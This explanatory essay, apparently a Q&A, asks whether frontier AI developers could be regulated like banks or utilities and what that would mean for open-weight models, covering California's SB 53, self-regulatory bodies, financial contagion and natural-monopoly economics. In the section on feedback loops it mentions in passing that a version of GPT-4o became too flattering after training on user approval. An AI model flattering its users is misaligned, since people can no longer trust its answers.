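# Could frontier AI developers become regulated like banks or utilities, and what would that mean for open-source models?

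## What does it mean to regulate an AI developer like a bank or a utility?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People often compare them with banks, electricity companies and telephone companies, which are under permanent government oversight. An authority decides whether these companies may open, inspects them while they operate and, in some cases, sets their prices. AI developers grew without such thorough oversight. Whether that should continue became a political issue in the United States in 2026, when the government twice intervened to restrict or delay access to new models and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a plan for a regulator.

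According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the heads of three AI developers each want oversight modelled on an existing institution. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded standards body like the one that polices US stockbrokers, and Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Other people propose regulating AI developers like banks or power companies. These labels are a poor guide to what a law would do, because each institution does many things and an AI law might copy only one or two of them. It is more useful to ask which duties a law would copy and what problems those duties solve in their original industry.

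### The developers and their models

California's frontier AI statute, SB 53 (text at CounselStack), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, together with its affiliates. A compute threshold gives companies a clear line, but it is only a proxy for what legislators care about, because operations measure the scale of training, not what the model can do (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*).

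The group is small by any definition. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, counted five to ten such firms in the United States and put the cost of producing a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on what AI oversight could take from finance, puts only three to six US companies at the point where catastrophic risks arise. But the findings of California's SB 53, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may eventually pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

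The demands a regulator can make of a developer depend heavily on how the developer releases its models. With a closed model, the company keeps the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) on its own or a partner's machines and sells access. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model that Anthropic sells in two forms. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone may use it. Organizations that want Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical work must apply through a verification program. Anthropic can therefore turn a customer away, watch for misuse and switch the model off. Thomas recounts that Anthropic had to switch off an earlier model, Fable 5, because the Commerce Department put it under export controls after its release. Informal negotiations later ended the restriction.

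Nobody can do that to an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the public repository Hugging Face in November 2026. Moonshot had already been selling access to the model through its own service, so a developer can sell access as closed developers do and also publish the weights. Anyone with enough computing power can now run a copy without ever communicating with Moonshot.

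"Open source" is a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative's definition requires that anyone be allowed to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. It also requires the developer to release the training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The permission requirement alone rules out Moonshot's licence for the previous model, Kimi K3. Willison (2026) noted that a company selling access to K3 needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its group's revenue passes $20 million in twelve months, and that Moonshot itself calls the model "open weight".

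Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, has released models that meet the stricter standard. It published the five models in *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026) with their training data, code and 1,707 snapshots taken during training. Such material lets outsiders do research that weights alone do not permit. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes how researchers used the data and snapshots of an earlier Ai2 model to show that paraphrased test questions can inflate a model's apparent progress. But the largest Olmicro model has 2.7 billion parameters, about a thousandth of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion. When politicians argue about "open-source" models at the frontier, they usually mean open-weight ones.

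A host is a company that runs a model on its own or rented machines and serves it to users, whether or not it trained the model. Kimi K3 is a 1.56-terabyte download, and Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue-sharing deals with US tech giants* cites analysts who think few users will run a model of that size themselves. Most will go through a host, and Willison found seven hosts offering K3 at the same time in July 2026. A host can see its customers' traffic and cut a customer off, much as the developer of a closed model can. Moonshot's licence also gives it some control over hosts, since almost every cloud platform that resells models is above the $20 million line, according to *Kimi's Tightrope*. Moonshot has no practical control over a person who runs a copy privately.

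### What banks put up with

A bank takes money that depositors can withdraw tomorrow and lends it to people who will repay over years. If depositors lose confidence and all withdraw their money at once, even a bank with good loans can fail. Its failure then hurts other banks that had lent to it, businesses that lose their credit, and taxpayers where the state guarantees deposits. Prudential regulation, the rules that keep financial firms sound, exists mainly because a bank's owners would otherwise ignore these losses to others.

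A bank needs a licence (in the United States, a charter) to take deposits, and regulators review its owners, managers and business plan before granting one. Capital rules then limit how far the bank may rely on borrowed money. Suppose a bank has made $100 of loans, using $92 from depositors and other lenders and $8 from its shareholders. The shareholders bear the first $8 of losses. If the regulator requires $12 instead, the bank can absorb 50% more in losses before anyone else is affected, but its shareholders must tie up more of their own money to support the same lending. Regulators also run stress tests, which estimate whether a bank's capital would last through a severe recession, and require the largest banks to write plans for their own orderly failure, known as living wills.

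Much of this would exist only on paper without supervision, meaning continuing oversight by examiners who can inspect the firm and demand changes. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* describes how this works in banking. Examiners may ask for almost any document, sit in on internal meetings and question staff, and large banks send them daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight most important bank holding companies. Some authorities, such as the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, station examiners permanently in the banks' offices, while British regulators tend not to. Examiners mostly test whether the bank manages its own risks well, but they sometimes examine its data themselves, either because a question is especially important or because they suspect that the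 bank has told them too little or misled them. The supervised firms usually pay for this through fees. Supervision is expensive and, according to the essay, makes sense only where accidents are very damaging and there are few firms.

Customer checks have a different purpose from capital rules. Banks must verify who their customers are and report suspicious transactions because criminals and sanctioned states would otherwise move money through them, which can happen even at a solvent bank. A law could therefore make AI developers check who is using a dangerous model without imposing anything like a capital rule, or impose such a rule without requiring the checks.

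### What utilities put up with

Governments began regulating electricity and telephone companies for another reason. A second set of wires down the same street costs about as much as the first and leaves each company with half the customers, so one company has often served a whole area. Its customers cannot easily leave, and without a regulator it could charge them what it liked.

Under the traditional US system, a state commission sets an electricity company's prices to cover its running costs plus a permitted return on the money invested in plant and wires. A company with $2 billion of annual running costs, $10 billion invested and a permitted return of 9 per cent may collect $2.9 billion a year, leaving aside taxes and depreciation. Access rules stop the owner of a network from using it against others. A telephone company must connect its rivals' calls, and a common carrier must serve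 everyone on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Under the duty to serve, a utility must supply every paying customer in its territory, including remote ones it serves at a loss, and it generally needs the regulator's permission to stop. In return, it has often had the territory to itself.

Utility regulation's central duty is to give customers access, but some commentators who compare AI to utilities have a different concern. Barros (2026), in *Frontier Models Will Be Regulated*, predicts that governments will regulate frontier models like nuclear power, telecommunications, electricity and water because the models could be used to attack power grids and water plants. That danger is a reason to restrict access. Bank-style and utility-style rules can conflict over access too. A developer with bank-like customer checks would have to refuse some applicants for a model such as Mythos, while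 a developer with a common carrier's duties would need a very good reason to refuse any.

| | Prudential regulation (banks) | Utility regulation (power, telephone) |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator controls | Entry, reliance on borrowed money, risk management, customer checks, plans for failure | Prices, rivals' access to the network, whom the firm must serve |
| What problem it addresses | Harm to outsiders when a bank fails or criminals use it | Customers who have few alternatives |
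| What it costs the firm | Extra shareholders' money, compliance staff, supervisors' fees, slower decisions | A ceiling on profit, unprofitable customers, less freedom to choose customers or withdraw |

### Between industry and state

Such rules could be written and enforced by a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private body that makes binding rules for its own industry under the supervision of a public agency. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for US brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), with a board of 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Congress has also set up an SRO for horse racing. According to Thomas, an SRO differs from a trade association in that firms have to join, the industry pays for it, and the agency can direct it or veto its decisions. Members can appeal its rulings to the agency and then to a federal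 court. The agency's degree of control varies. The SEC can rewrite an SRO's rules, whereas the federal energy regulator can order the power grid's SRO to propose a standard but, on Thomas's account, cannot penalize it for a poor proposal. An SRO for AI, which Hassabis and several others now want, could enforce bank-like examinations, utility-like access rules or neither, because the SRO model doesn't determine what duties firms have.

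### Two questions about AI developers

Are AI developers coming to be regulated like banks or utilities, in substance if not in name? If so, could companies keep releasing open-weight models under such rules? Many advocates of open models fear they couldn't. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that precautionary regulation would leave users and businesses dependent on a handful of firms that charge for access. This fear rests on three separate arguments, which people tend to conflate even though the evidence that would settle one has little bearing on the others.

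The fixed-cost argument is that an audit or a safety report costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, so it takes a bigger share of the small company's budget. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that certification requires, as Axios observes, but start-ups and open-source developers do not. California's legislators tried to address this problem while drafting SB 53. They first added a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare start-ups, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. They later raised it to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits, according to a later Assembly analysis. The argument is not specific to open weights, because small developers of closed models face the same costs and an open-weight developer can be rich. Moonshot, for example, raised more than $2 billion in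 May 2026, as Outlook Business reported.

The argument that open-weight developers cannot meet some duties does not depend on the cost of compliance. A law might require a developer to monitor its users, cut off the dangerous ones or shut the model down in an emergency. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do these things for copies on other people's machines. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down. The draft of SB 53 that the California State Assembly committee analysed called only for them to disclose whether they had it. Legislators can also place a duty on somebody else, and Thomas would make the companies that deploy open-weight models responsible for them, so the argument has to be tested for each duty separately.

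The exclusion argument holds that the largest developers support regulation, or try to shape it, because it will keep rivals out. This is a form of what economists call regulatory capture, a term with two meanings that are easily confused here. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* explains that it first referred to regulators protecting established firms from competition, and now covers any favour to the regulated firms at the public's expense, including lax enforcement. Lax enforcement would do open-weight developers no particular harm, but protecting established firms from competition could shut them out. Even Thomas, who wants a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) for AI, sees this risk, because whoever sets the membership criteria decides which firms bear the costs and which vote on the rules, and incumbents have an interest in setting those criteria to suit themselves. Under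 Thomas's plan, companies that deploy open-weight models would be outside the SRO and would take their rules from the government supervisor.

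## Do frontier AI developers create the problems that bank regulation was built to solve?

Governments regulate banks because a failing bank hurts people who never dealt with it, outsiders cannot judge its condition, depositors can rush to withdraw their money, trouble spreads from one bank to the next, and the state may feel forced to pay for a rescue. These problems are all financial. The damage starts when losses exceed what the shareholders put in, so financial rules can prevent much of it. A frontier developer can also run out of money, but its model could help somebody attack a payment system even while the company is financially healthy, and most bank rules don't address that risk.

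### Harm to outsiders

A bank's owners can lose only what they invested, which gives them a reason to take risks whose worst outcomes fall on others. AI developers have a similar incentive. A company that sells a model with strong hacking skills collects the revenue but bears only part of the harm if a customer misuses it. Banks are among the possible victims. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reported that advanced models had heightened banks' fears of an outage that would stop them sending money. *Financial Stability Should Be Central to the Fed's AI Agenda* (Judge, 2026, in Chinese) reports that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, held a meeting in April 2026 on how AI models might affect banks' cybersecurity.

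The comparison with banks is weaker when regulators try to measure risk. A bank examiner can look at a loan, the borrower's payment history and the estimated chance of default. An AI developer's balance sheet doesn't list dangerous capabilities. They show up in the accounts as revenue, if at all, because the same skill that finds software flaws for a defender also finds them for an attacker. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, notes that financial regulators understand the types of risk in their industry, whereas AI is full of "unknown unknowns".

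### What outsiders cannot check

Depositors cannot read a bank's loan files, so a bad bank can look like a good one until very late. This is one reason regulators station examiners inside banks. According to RAND's *How Can Platforms Deal with Toxic Content?* (2023), before the 2008 crisis nobody, including the firms, could really calculate the prices of the newest financial products. Officials trusted self-regulatory organizations such as stock exchanges to deal with the risks, and the crisis showed that these organizations had not.

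Outsiders have trouble examining both an AI developer's finances and its models. In *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, Moini objects that a company that valuable could tell the public almost nothing about its finances. US law requires a private company to publish regular reports mainly once it has 2,000 registered shareholders, or 500 who are not accredited (roughly, wealthy or professional) investors. A company with a few hundred large investors can stay below these thresholds at any valuation. Moini would add triggers based on measures such as revenue or valuation. Anthropic has since had to disclose its finances because it decided to sell shares to the public, so ordinary securities law can solve this problem without a bank-style regulator.

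Securities law does much less about the models. A developer knows far more than anyone outside about what an unreleased model can do and how well its safeguards held up in tests. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the information gap between companies and regulators is wider in AI than in finance and likely to grow. Bank-style supervision, in which examiners can see a company's internal files, fits this problem well, with one caution from the 2008 financial crisis. If a developer cannot predict how its model will behave, an examiner who only reads the developer's risk estimates will miss the same things, so examiners also need to be able to run tests.

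Graham Steele, a senior fellow at the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, uses the same financial history as evidence of what happens when officials leave an industry to police itself. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for an industry body but wants public oversight to take the lead. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Art of Evading Regulation* (2026) quotes the view that self-regulation can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework". Steele also wants to avoid rules that lock in a few incumbents and their investors. The article opens with the dangers of AI agents hacking computers without instruction, military uses and biological weapons, none of which a capital requirement would prevent.

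A Federal Reserve (2025) speech linked weak bank regulation during booms to more bank failures and worse recessions afterwards. The speech argued that regulation can weaken even when no rule is repealed, because officials fail to keep up with a changing industry. AI changes faster than banking, so rules written for it today could weaken in the same way.

### Could there be a run?

Suppose a bank holds $10 in cash and $90 in sound loans, financed by $92 from depositors and $8 from shareholders. After a rumour, depositors ask for $30. The bank pays out its $10 in cash and has to sell loans to raise the other $20. Buyers offer 70 cents on the dollar for a quick sale, so the bank must sell about $28.60 of loans and loses about $8.60, more than the shareholders' $8. The bank was solvent before the withdrawals, so its depositors caused the failure they feared, though each of them was sensible to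 withdraw once others had started. Deposit insurance and emergency loans from the central bank exist to remove that reason to withdraw.

AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI cannot suffer a classic bank run because they don't hold people's savings. Customers who lose confidence can cancel their subscriptions, which reduces future revenue but gives them no claim on money the company has tied up elsewhere. Shareholders can sell their shares to someone else but generally cannot demand their investment back from the company.

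A developer can still run short of cash, because it orders computing capacity years before it knows how much customers will buy. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.956 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments. The $895.4 billion alone equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

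About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments carries conditions or termination rights, and some payments run to 2045 (Radar Digital, *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments*, 2026). According to the filing, Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion under these contracts in the 12 months from the end of September 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045*, 2026). Four quarters of revenue like the third quarter's would total $67.8 billion, so Anthropic needs further growth or outside money to cover these contracts and its other costs. The plan is not absurd, because revenue has been growing very quickly, but it leaves little room for a bad year.

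Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its net loss of $23.3 billion makes its position look worse than it is, because most of that loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was much larger, at $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). OpenAI therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in.

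Anthropic's closest equivalent to a withdrawable deposit may be its computing contract with Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also owns a competing developer, xAI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and that either company can leave on 90 days' notice. That is long compared with a bank run but short compared with the time needed to build a data centre. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

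### How trouble could spread

Bank failures spread because banks lend to one another, a failing bank's rushed sales lower the value of other banks' assets, and depositors elsewhere start to doubt their own banks. If one AI developer failed because of its own problems, its rivals would probably gain customers. The financial links between developers, their suppliers and their lenders are more worrying.

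Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, discussed the financial links between AI developers and their suppliers in a speech on 16 November 2026, *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026). Large cloud companies and chipmakers hold more than $100 billion of shares in model developers and cloud start-ups, which use the money to buy chips and computing from the same investors, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). A chipmaker's sales can therefore look healthy partly because it is financing the buyers. If paying customers don't eventually replace that money, the developer loses its funding and the supplier loses both a customer and an investment.

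A chip lease for Anthropic shows how an AI developer's losses could spread to other companies. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an analysis on an investment site, described the roughly $36 billion deal in June 2026, before public confirmation that it had closed. A company set up for the purpose would borrow the money, buy Google's specialized chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders could sell the chips, and the chip company Broadcom had offered to support their resale value for the safer part of the debt. Anthropic's difficulties would then cost Broadcom money, perhaps when few buyers wanted chips. Judge notes that chips make up about half the cost of an AI data centre and are largely useless after three to five years, so the collateral may lose its value faster than borrowers repay the debt.

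AI firms' financial obligations are now large enough to concern the regulators who oversee banks. In November 2026, the Fed put AI at the top of its list of threats to US financial stability, according to Whitehead (2026), in *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*. It expects the seven largest AI firms to have more than $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets by the end of the year. Their off-balance-sheet obligations, such as leases, energy contracts and resale guarantees, could exceed $3 trillion, though that figure is the maximum face value, not a forecast of losses. Gomes (2026), in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*, stresses that it is hard to see who would bear any losses. Wood (2026), in *Q&A*, notes that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, also covered AI in its reports to the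 G20.

Despite those totals, Barr expected limited direct losses, because the debt behind the boom was still limited and the largest banks had plenty of capital. Spending and borrowing by the big cloud companies had not yet passed the levels of the telecommunications boom that began in 1995. He worried more that hedge funds, which have borrowed heavily, might have to sell assets quickly after a sharp fall in prices, pushing them down further. Judge also expects trouble outside the banks, because many lenders to data centres are private funds that depend on short-term borrowing. If doubts about data-centre debt cut off that borrowing, the funds would have to sell into a falling market, as happened in 2007.

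The firms that finance AI could face a run, and a capital rule for OpenAI would do little about it. Limits on hedge-fund borrowing, disclosure by private lenders and checks by banks on their exposure would address the risk more directly, and financial regulators could adopt them without deciding how to regulate models.

### Too big to fail, or fit for bankruptcy

The phrase "too big to fail" describes a loop. Lenders expect the government to rescue a firm, so they charge it less interest. The firm then borrows more and grows, which makes its failure more damaging and a rescue more likely. Taxpayers cover the losses if the firm fails, even though shareholders kept the profits from good years.

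OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, provoked an argument in November 2025 by suggesting that a federal "backstop" could help finance the company's data centres. She withdrew the suggestion within a day, and Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, by the political campaign group The People United, still cites the suggestion, without mentioning the retraction, in a letter asking members of Congress to promise not to rescue AI companies.

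In *No AI company is too big to fail* (2026), Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, wants Congress to rule out a rescue now. He points out that the AI sector lost $500 billion of value in the first six days of a scandal involving the chipmaker Nvidia and its former chief executive. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer likewise urges officials to prepare to refuse a bailout. But such promises are easiest to make when nobody is asking for money. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a report published by Vanderbilt University, predicts that after a crash Congress would scramble to pass quick reforms and shelve slower, broader ones.

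The pressure would come more from the size of the investment boom than from any one developer. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* presents a projection by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the build-out will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63 per cent of US economic output a year. That is a larger share of the economy than past booms in railways, highways or telecommunications took up. If the spending stopped suddenly, builders, electricity companies and lenders would suffer. Judge expects the Fed to face demands to guarantee data-centre debt and the funds that hold it, much as it supported money-market funds in 2020. OpenAI's shareholders might get nothing from such a rescue.

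Ordinary bankruptcy could probably deal with the developer itself. In a typical US reorganization, a court stops creditors from seizing assets while the company keeps operating. Shareholders usually lose most or all of their stake, and creditors take over the business or sell it. Banks have a separate process because their customers would leave long before a court had finished. A developer's customers might leave too, but its most important assets would survive. The weights would still work, and another company could buy them and hire the staff. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued during the backstop controversy that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place.

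Schneier and Sanders argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government should take over failed developers and run their research as national laboratories, without paying off executives or investors, because the companies are "too valuable to let die". But their description of the industry supports the case for bankruptcy instead. They describe the best models as nearly identical products that lose their value within months and face free competitors only slightly behind. If so, most customers could replace a failed developer fairly easily, and the public would be buying models that would soon lose their value.

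I would not rely on bankruptcy for everything. Court protection holds off existing creditors, but a developer still has to pay for the computing it uses each day, and lenders might not want to finance that. A court selling the model weights also has to repay creditors, so it may not choose the buyer with the best security. Governments can plan to keep the service running and the weights secure while still letting shareholders and lenders take their losses.

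### Capital, insurance and plans for failure

A capital requirement for an AI developer would force it to rely more on shareholders' money and less on debt. It would then survive a larger drop in revenue, and its owners would have more to lose from lawsuits, which might make them somewhat more careful. The requirement would not change what the model can do or who uses it. Regulators would also struggle to decide how much capital to require. A bank's regulator can use decades of defaults to estimate how much a portfolio of mortgages might lose, but nobody has comparable data for a model that helps design a pathogen. Capital also could not undo the deaths that such a pathogen caused.

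Insurance addresses the problem more directly because it pays victims and gives the insurer a reason to inspect the developer. Insurers could also charge developers more for poor safeguards. But insurers set premiums from past claims, and they have little history for catastrophic AI accidents. They also rely on losses occurring independently. Fires in different towns rarely start on the same night, while a flaw in one popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. US nuclear law deals with rare, very large losses by making reactor operators buy insurance and contribute to a common pool after an accident, with a cap on total liability. A similar pool for AI could compensate victims up to a limit, but someone would still have to bear the losses above it.

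Reserves would help keep a service running after its owner failed. Six months of payments under Anthropic's SpaceX contract would cost $7.5 billion, not counting salaries or other suppliers. A plan for failure, similar in purpose to a bank's living will, could reduce that cost by limiting service to the customers who need continuity most, such as hospitals and payment companies. The developer could place a copy of the weights with a secure custodian and agree terms in advance with a host that would run the model for a limited time. It would also need to keep some safety staff, because a model running with no one watching for misuse is more dangerous than one that is switched off.

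Publishing a model's weights automatically provides some continuity of service. If Moonshot went bankrupt, the companies hosting Kimi K3 could keep serving it, subject to the licence, and people with private copies would be unaffected. But for the same reason, nobody could withdraw the model if it proved dangerous. Regulators would therefore favour open weights if they cared only about continuity, but forbid them if they cared only about being able to shut a model down.

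### Bank supervisors and their AI suppliers

Bank supervisors already have some reach over developers, because banks buy AI from them. One concern is that an outage would hit many banks on the same day. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, adds that banks relying on a few dominant models may react to a shock in the same way and make it worse, which could happen even without an outage.

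US supervisors can examine some services that outside firms perform for banks. Their guidance on the models banks use, SR 26-2, excludes generative AI and AI agents. The group Better Markets wants supervisors to reverse that exclusion, arguing that it leaves banks to govern the riskiest and least understood systems without a rulebook.

Britain and the European Union can oversee important suppliers more directly. The British Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure or disruption could threaten the financial system, and regulators can then set resilience standards and demand information. In January 2026 a House of Commons committee criticized the Treasury for not having designated any companies, and urged it to designate major AI and cloud suppliers by the end of the year. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, European authorities can inspect critical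 technology suppliers and make recommendations to them. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

Google is a frontier developer, and banks often buy other developers' models through the big clouds, so this oversight already extends to the computers that run many frontier models. It concerns whether a service stays available and secure for financial firms, not whether a model could help someone make a weapon. It also depends on the bank having a supplier. If a bank downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the supervisor can question the bank, but the model's developer may not know that the bank uses it.

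## Are frontier AI developers natural monopolies or essential services, like power and telephone companies?

Training a frontier model, like wiring a city for electricity, costs a huge sum upfront, but serving each extra customer then costs little. Some economists and lawyers therefore expect one or two firms to dominate AI. That has not happened yet. Three companies sell most of the access to closed models, but they keep overtaking one another, and anyone with enough machines can offer open-weight models that trail theirs by a few months. Most customers therefore don't need price controls. The case for limiting whom a developer may refuse to serve is stronger, because even a developer without a monopoly can ruin a business that depends on its model by cutting off access.

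### One training run or two

An industry is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. In the simplest version, F is the fixed cost of training a model, c is the cost of running it for one more unit of use, and q is the number of units sold. The average cost of a unit is then:

AC = F/q + c

Developers bill customers for tokens, which are fragments of words. Suppose training a model costs $3 billion, running it costs $1 per unit of a million tokens, and customers want a billion units. One developer can supply them at an average cost of $4 per unit, with $3 going to training and $1 to running the model. If two developers each train a model and split the customers evenly, each spreads $3 billion over half a billion units, and the average cost rises to $7 per unit. The total cost of the same service rises from $4 billion to $7 billion because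 the model training is paid for twice.

Competition may not last in such a market. Once both developers have paid for training, each gains by undercutting the other as long as the price is above $1, but at $1 neither recovers any of its $3 billion. Eventually one gives up, and the survivor can charge more than $4. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, reported that the leading developers' prices barely covered their running costs, as this reasoning predicts. They worry that AI will follow the digital platforms of the early 2000s, which lost money for years until a few survivors could raise their prices. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, think that machine learning has the characteristics of a natural monopoly and that a small oligopoly already controls the technology AI applications depend on.

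*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the main reply, which is that a fixed cost is large or small only relative to the size of the market. If customers in the example want ten billion units instead of one billion, a second developer still duplicates $3 billion of training, but this adds 23 per cent to the total cost instead of 75 per cent. Customers may accept that extra cost in return for a choice of developers.

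| Units sold | Average cost, one developer | Average cost, two developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $4.00 | $7.00 |
| 10 billion | $1.30 | $1.60 |

Goldstein and Salib estimate the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion and OpenAI's running costs at around $5 billion, against expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. These rough figures leave out most of the research behind the model. The market has also grown considerably since then, as Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue shows.

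### What the formula leaves out

A power line lasts for decades, but a frontier model loses most of its commercial value within months. If a model costs $3 billion to train and sells a billion units a year for three years, training adds $1 to the cost of each unit. If a better model replaces it after six months, training adds $6. Rapid obsolescence therefore makes it more expensive for several companies to each train their own model, which favours monopoly. But it also forces the leader to win its customers again with every new model, and a company that missed one generation can enter with the next if it can raise the money.

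Newcomers have entered the market. In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. A year later, 14 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers. One of them, Elon Musk's xAI, reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

Customers have also moved between developers. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites an investment firm's estimates that OpenAI's share of business spending on model access fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27 per cent in 2025, when Anthropic had 40 per cent and Google 21 per cent. Together, the three still had 88 per cent. Fideres' *The A.I. Boom Is Following a Familiar Script* reports that the combined consumer share of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rose from about 85 per cent in 2025 to 91 per cent in 2026. The market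 is an oligopoly whose members compete hard, but it could still become less competitive.

The cost of catching up falls quickly. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, a rival could match the $3 billion model for $375 million two years later. Their best example is V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained in late 2024 for just over $5 million. V3 performed far better than GPT-4, which had cost more than $100 million. They acknowledge that the $5 million excludes the research that made such a cheap run possible, but point out that OpenAI's figure has similar omissions.

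But the cost of building the best model of the day has risen. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier systems roughly tripled every year. At that rate, a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers. The market is also growing, though, and Korinek and Vipra could not say whether costs or expected profits would grow faster. Natural monopoly is therefore a more plausible worry for developers of the best models than for those a few months behind.

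Two feedback loops could also turn a small lead into a lasting one. In the first, the developer of a popular model collects more data from users, which improves the model and attracts more users. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which this loop pushes the industry towards natural monopoly once data feedback is strong enough relative to how quickly data lose their value. Goldstein and Salib doubt that the loop is strong. Developers now improve models largely by having them practise on problems with checkable answers, and designing good problems matters more than having many users. Training a model too heavily on users' approval can even make it worse, as OpenAI found when a version of GPT-4o became too flattering.

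In the second loop, which is harder to dismiss, the developer with the best internal model can use it to write code and do research for the next one, so its lead may grow each time. Korinek and Vipra warn that this could lead to a large monopoly unless progress becomes harder at the same pace. The turnover among leading developers since 2023 would then be a poor guide to the future.

Ramzanali and Rajan take little comfort from turnover among leading developers. They describe a "serial monopoly", in which each new leader has a few months to exploit its position, and suggest that application developers could suffer more under a series of such leaders than under one ordinary monopolist. However, in the data they cite, several suppliers were nearly as good as the leader, which makes it easier for a business to switch. McNish (2026), in the *Vermont Law Review*, includes low product differentiation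 and sufficient time as an apparent natural monopoly among the criteria for identifying one. No AI developer has yet led for long enough to meet the time criterion.

### Setting a developer's prices

Suppose a government decided to regulate a developer's prices anyway. The traditional American method for electricity companies can be written as a formula:

R = O + (B × r)

R is the permitted revenue. O is the year's operating costs, including depreciation, which is the part of the plant's value used up that year. B is the asset base, the money invested in plant and not yet recovered, and r is the permitted return.

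A hypothetical developer spends $4 billion a year running its service, has just spent $6 billion training a model, and is permitted a 10 per cent return. If the commission expects the model to last five years, depreciation is $1.2 billion a year and the return is $0.6 billion in the first year, so the developer may collect $5.8 billion that year. If a rival makes the model obsolete after twelve months, the developer still has $4.8 billion to recover. Either customers keep paying for the obsolete model for four more years, or shareholders take the loss and demand a higher return next time.

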